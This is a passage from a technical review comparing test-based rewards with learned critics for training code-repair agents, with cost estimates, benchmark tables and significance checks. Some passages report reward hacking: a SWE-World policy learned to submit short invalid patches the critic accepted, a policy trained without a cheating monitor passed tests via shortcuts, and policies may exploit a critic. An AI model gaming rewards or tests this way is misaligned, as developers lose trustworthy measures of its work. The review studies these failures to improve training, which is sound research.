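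Zhao's team saves money by sharing environments. Its agent builds at most ten environments per project, then tries each remaining pull request in the environment with the closest pull request number. If the tests fail there, the team discards the pull request. The average project yields 19 tasks.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, describe a third collection, OpenSWE, whose environments and scripts are all public:

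| Collection | Pull requests at the start | Runnable tasks | Yield | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Universe | 33.3 million | 807,693 | 2.4% | 52,960 |
| Scale-SWE (Zhao's team) | 6 million | about 100,000 | 1.7% | 5,200 |
| OpenSWE | 572,114 | 45,320 | 7.9% | 12,800 |

The yields are not directly comparable because the teams filtered their pull requests at different stages. SWE-Universe did most of its filtering before the agent built any environments. The Qwen Team removed very large changes and pull requests without tests, and favoured those with a linked issue, which left about a million pull requests. The agent built working environments for 75.9% of these.

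On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, the Qwen Team's model succeeded with 85% of those in Python but only 57.5% of those in C or C++. Multilingual collections can also be small, such as the 3,005 tasks in ten languages reported in *MEnvAgent* (2026). A critic that needs no environment would therefore save more effort on C and C++ than on Python, although R4P, the critic that judges four patches side by side, was developed for Python.

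OpenSWE's environments cost $891,000, or $19.66 each. Fu and colleagues then spent another $576,000 on attempting the tasks and removing those that were too easy or impossible. About 9,000 environments remained, at a total cost of roughly $163 each. This figure overstates the cost of preparing the environments, because the spending also paid for about 13,000 selected attempts that the team used as training examples.

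### How many fixes come with tests

Test-based methods have to leave out fixes that come without tests, which were the majority in a count by Xu and colleagues. The count covered 11,854 popular Python projects, none of them in SWE-bench Verified. Of the projects' 610,804 pull requests, 364,628 met the team's requirements, and only 102,494 of those (28.11%) came with tests. In one passage, Xu and colleagues mistakenly give 28.11% as the share without tests, but the counts in their appendix put that share at 71.89%.

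A critic could therefore draw on about 3.6 times as many fixes from these projects. This was a strong argument for critics in 2025, when, according to Xu's team, existing collections held fewer than 5,000 real tasks with working environments. The argument is weaker now that newer collections are available. SWE-Universe alone has more than twice as many tasks as the qualifying pull requests Xu's team found, because it covers more languages and many more projects.

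Agents can also write missing tests. Zhao's team uses an agent that writes tests, runs them in the finished environment and revises them. Four doctoral students checked 100 of the resulting tasks and judged 94 valid. This is encouraging, but a sample of 100 cannot show how often the tests would reject an unusual but correct repair.

A training run of 300 steps with 64 tasks per step needs at most 19,200 tasks, or fewer if some are repeated. OpenSWE has more than twice that many, but only about 9,000 remained after filtering. Chen and colleagues also found vague descriptions and mismatched tests in SWE-Universe, and their automatic quality check agrees with human labels only 78.72% of the time. Good tasks now seem scarcer than runnable ones, at least for Python.

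### Scoring a patch

R4P took less than a second per patch on average, using two graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Tests took an average of 50 seconds on a server with 64 processor cores. Xu and colleagues timed the tests on the reference patches for SWE-bench Verified, which are working fixes, but a policy's patches can contain very slow code or infinite loops. While the team was training its agent, 29 of 49 validation tasks reached the 30-minute time limit. If the other 20 took 50 seconds each, the average would be about 18 minutes. The paper does not explain how the 49 tasks were chosen or whether overloaded machines contributed, so 18 minutes may not be typical.

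Each step of the agent's training used 64 tasks with eight patches per task, or 512 patches. At 50 seconds each, testing them one after another would take about 7.1 hours. Testing 64 at a time would cut this to 6.7 minutes, provided the tests did not slow each other down. More machines would not speed up the slowest patch, however, and if one patch is stuck in a loop, the whole step may have to wait 30 minutes for it. A shorter time limit would reduce the wait but would also reject correct patches in projects with slow tests.

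### From seconds to dollars

A second on two graphics processors and a second on a 64-core server have different prices and use different amounts of energy, so R4P's 50-fold advantage in speed is not a 50-fold saving. Xu's team reports neither money nor energy, but a rough estimate is possible. *Features as Rewards* (2026) gives a price of $2.40 an hour for an H200, a larger graphics processor than the ones R4P used. Suppose that a 64-core server costs $3 an hour, an invented price, and that each test run uses four cores, the number Fu's team gives each container. A server with enough memory could then run 16 tests at once:

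| Method | Time for 512 patches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R4P, 1 second per patch | 8.5 minutes | $0.68 |
| Tests, one at a time | 7.1 hours | $21.33 |
| Tests, 16 at a time on one server | 27 minutes | $1.33 |
| Tests, 16 at a time on each of four servers | 6.7 minutes | $1.33 |

When the servers are fully used, running the tests costs about twice as much as running R4P, and four servers finish sooner than R4P. Over 300 steps, R4P would save about $200. It would save about $6,200 if the tests ran one at a time, and about $8,500 if they ran 16 at a time but took 18 minutes each. Idle time could cancel the saving. If each training step lasts an hour and R4P's processors spend most of it waiting for patches, they cost $4.80 per step instead of $0.68.

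Critics also differ greatly in price. *Features as Rewards* compares two learned rewards for checking factual claims, a task unrelated to code, over 300 training steps of 32,768 samples each. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge would have cost at least $344,064 in web searches alone. The paper's own method used about $3,818 of processor time, roughly a ninetieth as much. Long written reasoning also takes a lot of computing. Xu's team built R4P on an older Qwen model because the newer one wrote about 32,000 tokens of reasoning with its thinking mode on and judged much worse with it off.

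### Building the critic

R4P's training labels came from running tests on 14,628 patches, which is 203 hours of test time at 50 seconds per patch. The example above would use as many test runs in 29 steps, so the critic reduces the total number of test runs if training lasts longer than that. But the labels depended on SWE-Gym's 2,438 environments, which would cost about $48,000 at OpenSWE's average price. Training R4P then took 225 steps of reinforcement learning, with 128 groups of patches per step and 16 judgements per group, or 460,800 judgements in all.

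*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. Three models produced more than 400,000 attempts at repair tasks. Many were incomplete or contained faulty commands, which left about 100,000 usable attempts, labelled by tests. Training the critic took around 20 hours on four machines with H100 graphics processors. If each machine had eight, that is 640 processor-hours, or about $1,500 at $2.40 an hour. Producing the attempts probably cost much more. The team's reinforcement learning used 1,024 attempts per step, so 400,000 attempts would have supplied about 390 steps.

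A critic that only picks the best of several finished attempts might need less training data. In the team's experiments, the benefit of more data for selection levelled off at around 25,000 training examples. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew, because each extra attempt could be a wrong patch that received a very high score. More data continued to improve calibration, which is how well the scores match the observed share of correct patches. The average mismatch was 0.481 with 500 examples and about a seventh of that with 100,000. A critic that supplies rewards may therefore need more labels than one that only selects patches.

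### Reading long attempts

SWE-RM reads the whole attempt, including every command and its output. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and an attempt that does not fit gets no score. Shum and colleagues measured how much this matters:

| Context window (tokens) | Attempts the critic could score | Resolve rate when choosing among 32 attempts |
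|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Earlier critics, including the one trained on SWE-Gym, mostly had context windows of 32,000 tokens. Such a critic could have scored only one in eight of these attempts. The longest attempts tend to be on the hardest bugs, so a small window would leave the policy without a reward where one would be most useful.

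The largest window needs about twice as much graphics memory as the 32,000-token one. Shum's team says both windows take about the same time, because the critic reads all the tokens in parallel and writes only one. A longer attempt still requires more computation, so the cost per attempt rises even if the processing time stays the same.

R4P reduces computation by reading only the issue and the patches. It judges four patches at a time, so scoring 512 patches takes 128 calls. But it cannot detect from the issue and patches alone whether the agent copied a published fix.

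### When a critic saves money

A critic saves the most money on bugs that have neither tests nor an environment. Building environments for the 262,134 untested pull requests that Xu's team found would cost about $5.2 million at OpenSWE's average price, and someone would still have to write the tests. A critic needs neither environments nor tests if the agent never runs code, as in the team's experiment. The critic might also save a few thousand dollars on scoring, which is little by comparison.

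Most repair agents run code while they work, so they need an environment whether the reward comes from tests or a critic. For these agents, a critic replaces only the final test run, which often takes little computing once the environment exists. Environments may also come to need less computing. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes container-free reinforcement learning for repair agents and times preparation, rollouts and reward calculation separately, which would make it easier to see how much time a critic could save.

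Scoring with a hybrid reward that runs the tests on every patch costs more than scoring with tests alone, because the developer also pays for the critic. The hybrid can be worth the extra money only if it trains a better policy or reaches the same result in fewer steps. When a critic replaces some of the tests, retraining it as the policy changes brings back part of the testing cost, since each round needs newly labelled patches.

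Generating the policy's attempts may cost more than scoring them with either method. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens used when a model attempted each SWE-bench Verified task eight times and a critic chose the best attempt. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the attempts alone used 25.19 million tokens per task. Scoring them with SWE-RM brought the total to 25.67 million, an increase of 1.9%. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, because models differ in size and reading a token usually costs less than writing one.

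A critic can reduce this larger amount of computation by judging attempts before they are finished, which final tests cannot do. Yao and colleagues stopped each training attempt after a fixed number of turns and had a model score it against a list of criteria for that task, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code. Training this way used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on complete attempts, without lowering the final score. But the criteria came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, labelled with test results, and the 52.7% figure excludes the computation used to produce them.

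## What the training comparisons show

A reward that takes fewer resources to compute is of little use if it trains a worse repair model. A fair comparison would train the same policy on the same bugs several times, changing only the reward. Few teams have done this for code repair. R4P's developers trained an agent on a critic's verdicts but did not train one on test results, and *Nemotron-Cascade* compared a judge with text similarity rather than with tests. Shum and colleagues came closest in December 2025, when they trained the same policy in separate runs with tests, with their critic SWE-RM, and with both.

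### A critic that selects well but trains badly

SWE-RM is a language model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Like the SWE-Gym critic, it scores an attempt using its probabilities of answering YES or NO when asked whether the attempt resolved the issue.

Fail-to-pass tests supplied the labels for SWE-RM's training data. Its developers dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because such failures often result from a vague issue or an unfair test. When SWE-RM picks one of 32 attempts per task, it raises the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

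Earlier projects mostly judged their critics by this kind of selection, which poorly predicted how well they would work in training. In early trials, two critics improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When these critics supplied the reward, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, but reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Suppose two critics score the patches from the timeout example, along with a patch D that still crashes:

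| Patch | Verdict | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | correct | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both critics select patch A. When used as rewards, critic 1's scores give advantages of +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30, while critic 2's give +1.09, −1.53, +0.65 and −0.22. Training with critic 2 would penalise the valid patch B most heavily and make the wrong default in patch C more common.

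### AUC and calibration error

Shum and colleagues therefore use two further measures. One, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has four such pairs: A with C, A with D, B with C and B with D. Critic 1 orders all four correctly, for an AUC of 1. Critic 2 correctly orders only the two pairs that include A, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

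Expected calibration error measures how far the critic's scores are from the share of attempts that are correct. The team sorts attempts into ten ranges by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each range, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of attempts in its range. Suppose a critic gives 60 attempts a score of 0.9, and 36 of them (60%) are correct. It gives another 40 a score of 0.2, and 4 of them (10%) are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

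The two critics in the early trials differed by 0.095 in AUC, so the worse one put roughly 10 more of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Its calibration error was also three times as large. Each critic learned from 20,000 attempts. The better one's data came from several models and task collections, with two successes for every failure. The worse one's data came from one outside model and one task collection, with four failures for every success.

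The trials show that selection results can mislead, but they don't show which defect caused the collapse, because the worse critic did worse on both measures. Shum and colleagues argue that each defect is harmful on its own. According to their derivation, a perfectly calibrated critic would on average push the policy in the same direction as the true labels, but that cannot be right in general. If a policy fixes 30% of bugs, a critic that scores every attempt 0.3 has a calibration error of 0, but every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing.

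Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving all of a critic's scores would ruin its calibration but leave the advantages unchanged. Calibration matters more when a developer adds the critic's score to a test result, because the size of the score then determines how much it counts relative to the test.

The team calculated the published AUC over 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so many of the pairs it compares are attempts at different bugs. A critic that could only tell which bugs were easy could do well on these pairs and still be unable to rank attempts at the same bug, which is the only comparison that training uses. An AUC calculated separately for each bug would be a better guide to how useful the critic is for training.

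A larger experiment confirms that selection hides poor calibration. The team trained critics on equal amounts of data with different mixtures of passing and failing attempts, then tested them on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash:

| Passing to failing attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Resolve rate when choosing among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
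| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The resolve rates differ by at most 1.8 points, although the largest calibration error is more than four times the smallest. A critic trained on attempts from several models had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.148 for one trained only on Flash's own attempts and 0.113 for one trained only on another model's.

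### Adding the critic's score to the test result

For the hybrid reward, the team adds the critic's score to a fixed amount that depends on the outcome:

reward = 1 + score, if the tests pass

reward = −0.5 + score, if the agent did not finish

reward = score, otherwise

The critic's score lies between 0 and 1, so a passing attempt earns between 1 and 2 and any other attempt earns at most 1. A resolved patch therefore never ranks below an unresolved one, and the critic mainly orders attempts with the same outcome. However, an unfinished attempt can earn more than a finished failure. For example, an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 earns 0.4, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.2.

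In a group with one passing attempt, the hybrid reward changes the advantages as follows:

| Outcome | Critic's score | Hybrid reward | Advantage with hybrid | Advantage with tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1.59 | +1.73 |
| fails | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.58 |
| fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| unfinished | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.09 | −0.58 |

The passing attempt keeps most of its advantage, and the failures now differ from one another. In a group where every attempt passes, or every attempt finishes and fails, the fixed amounts are equal and cancel out, so only the critic's scores determine the advantages. With test rewards alone, the policy would learn nothing from such a group. The critic therefore adds the most information in these groups, where no test result limits its mistakes.

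The fixed amounts also preserve the tests' mistakes. If a narrow test wrongly rejects patch B and a lenient one wrongly accepts patch C, B earns at most 1 and C earns at least 1, however the critic scores them.

### Results with tests, a critic and both

The policy started from the same 30-billion-parameter base model as the critic and was then fine-tuned on examples of agents at work. Reinforcement learning used tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with 16 attempts per task and up to 100 steps per attempt. The training method, GSPO, calculates advantages as GRPO does but limits the size of each update based on the whole attempt instead of each token.

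On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reward produced a resolve rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The policy trained with the critic alone improved quickly at first but more weakly later. Shum and colleagues attribute the early speed to the critic's graded scores and the later weakness to its errors. The pattern would also fit a policy that had begun to exploit the critic, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

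The team also tested the trained models on three other repair benchmarks and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and critic | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Critic alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
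| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The critic alone and the tests alone gave nearly the same results. They differed by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is one task out of 300. This is encouraging for developers who have many bugs without tests, but every task in this experiment had tests, and the critic had learned from test results.

The last row comes from another critic, trained on only 5,000 attempts, whose selection results were comparable to SWE-RM's. The policy trained with it scored 8 to 15 points below the one trained with tests alone, so a poor critic lowered scores in these runs far more than a good one raised them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the 12.3-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

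Two features of the experiment may have favoured the hybrid reward. First, the test reward used only fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else could still receive the full reward. A fuller test suite might have trained a better policy and left less for the critic to add. Second, the hybrid reward penalised unfinished attempts by 0.5, whereas the test reward was either 0 or 1. This penalty is a fixed rule that needs no critic, but no run combined it with the test reward alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

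### Checking the three-point gap

The difference between 54.8% and 51.8% is 15 tasks, 274 against 259. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.548 × 0.452 / 500 + 0.518 × 0.482 / 500) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The gap is slightly smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +9 points.

However, both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test is more appropriate. It uses only the tasks that only one model solved. A 15-task lead would be significant at the usual 5% level if there were at most about 57 such tasks, for instance 36 that only the hybrid model solved and 21 that only the other solved. Shum and colleagues do not give the number of such tasks.

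Repeated runs of other agents suggest that the number of disagreements was probably higher. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two agent frameworks and two temperature settings, running each configuration ten times. One model, Devstral-2, solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five runs but only 49.1% in all five, so its results varied on 27.1% of tasks. Two of its runs would therefore disagree on 54 to 81 tasks on average. For DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model, the same calculation gives 75 to 112 tasks. The policies that Shum's team trained scored between these two models, and two differently trained models should disagree at least as often as two runs of the same one. With 75 disagreements, the p-value would be 0.08.

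Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much an unchanged agent's overall score varies between runs. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Shum and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token, but greedy decoding does not remove the variation. Small numerical differences on the processor can change one early word, which changes the next command and eventually the patch. In one case, two greedy runs had identical reasoning for 93 tokens before they diverged, and only one fixed the bug.

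Reliably detecting a three-point gain would take four evaluation runs of each model, according to the method Bjarnason and colleagues use, but Shum and colleagues scored one attempt per task. More evaluation runs would still not show how much the result depends on chance during training. Only repeated training runs can show that, and Shum and colleagues report none.

The hybrid model led on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.0 points. This consistency makes luck in the evaluation a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make luck in training less likely, because all five scores come from the same trained models and one lucky run would raise them all. The hybrid reward was probably better here, though the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

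### Other comparisons from 2026

Cao and He offer the best support for this result because they repeated their training with three random seeds. They report a gain of 3.7 points on SWE-bench Lite, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.5. However, that gain reflects their whole method, not just the reward. For example, limiting the trained model to one round of patches per bug lowered its score from 18.3% to 16.8%.

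In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) went further than R4P's developers and removed program execution from all of training. When the agent runs a command that would execute the project's code, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits a patch, a critic reads it with the reference patch and the tests, writes the report it expects the tests to produce, and judges whether the patch passes or fails. Both models had learned from real runs.

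Reinforcement learning in this simulated environment raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.0% to 55.0% and a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 25.6% to 30.0%, both measured with real tests. Each gain is less than two standard errors by the unpaired calculation, and the team did not train a policy with real tests for comparison. In a comparison of training examples, a model that imitated 5,700 attempts from the simulated environment scored 52.2%, and one that imitated the same number from real environments scored 51.4%, a difference of four tasks.

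*SWE-World* also describes a collapse like the one in Shum's early trials. When the critic gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the policy's attempts became much shorter after about 20 steps. According to Sun and colleagues, the policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the critic accepted. In a separate test with 4,000 training examples, written reasoning raised the critic's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

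This is the opposite of the result in mathematics, where a verifier that wrote out its reasoning was easier to fool. However, SWE-RM gives its verdict in a single token and still trained a policy successfully, so written reasoning is not essential for judging code. SWE-RM had far more training data and read the whole attempt, including the output of real commands, which may have made up for the lack of written reasoning.

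The main comparisons differ in more than the reward:

| Project | Tests alone | With a critic | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | 51.8% | 54.8%, with tests | penalty for unfinished attempts |
| Cao and He (SWE-bench Lite) | 14.6% | 18.3%, with tests | critic also used after training |
| *BOOSTAPR* | 36.1% | 38.3%, whole-patch critic in place of tests | training algorithm |
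| *SWE-World* | no such run | 55.0%, critic in place of tests | simulated command output |

Yao and colleagues compared training configurations that differed only in the reward and the number of turns before each update. Their method, in which a critic scores partial attempts against a list of criteria, trained more steadily and ended with a higher average resolve rate over three folds of SWE-bench Verified. Since the attempts were also shorter, the critic's scores may not explain all of the improvement.

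### Scoring the trained models with tests

All these comparisons use tests to score the finished models, which may miss some of a critic's effects. If a critic rewards an unusual but valid repair, the policy may write more repairs of that kind, and a narrow benchmark test will count them as failures. A critic might also lead the policy to write smaller or clearer patches, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure size or clarity.

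The noise formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model trained with tests writes correct patches for 50% of bugs and a model trained with a critic does so for 53%. The benchmark accepts 10% of wrong patches from either model. It accepts 90% of the first model's correct patches but only 85% of the second's, because more of them differ from the reference. The measured scores are then:

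- trained with tests: 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 50.0%
- trained with a critic: 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.53 = 49.8%

A real gain of three points would disappear. These rates are invented, and the effect is probably smaller for SWE-RM because its labels came from tests, so it had little chance to learn what tests miss. The effect could be larger for a critic trained on human judgements.

Test-based scores can also overstate the ability of a model that has learned to exploit tests. In the Qwen Team's experiment, the policy trained without a cheating monitor had the higher overall pass rate but far fewer clean passes. If training with tests alone teaches a policy similar shortcuts, and those shortcuts also work on the benchmark, the comparison will understate the benefit of a critic that discourages them. Developers could check for both effects by running the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* on the trained models'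 patches, and by having reviewers judge a sample without knowing which reward was used to train the model that wrote each patch.
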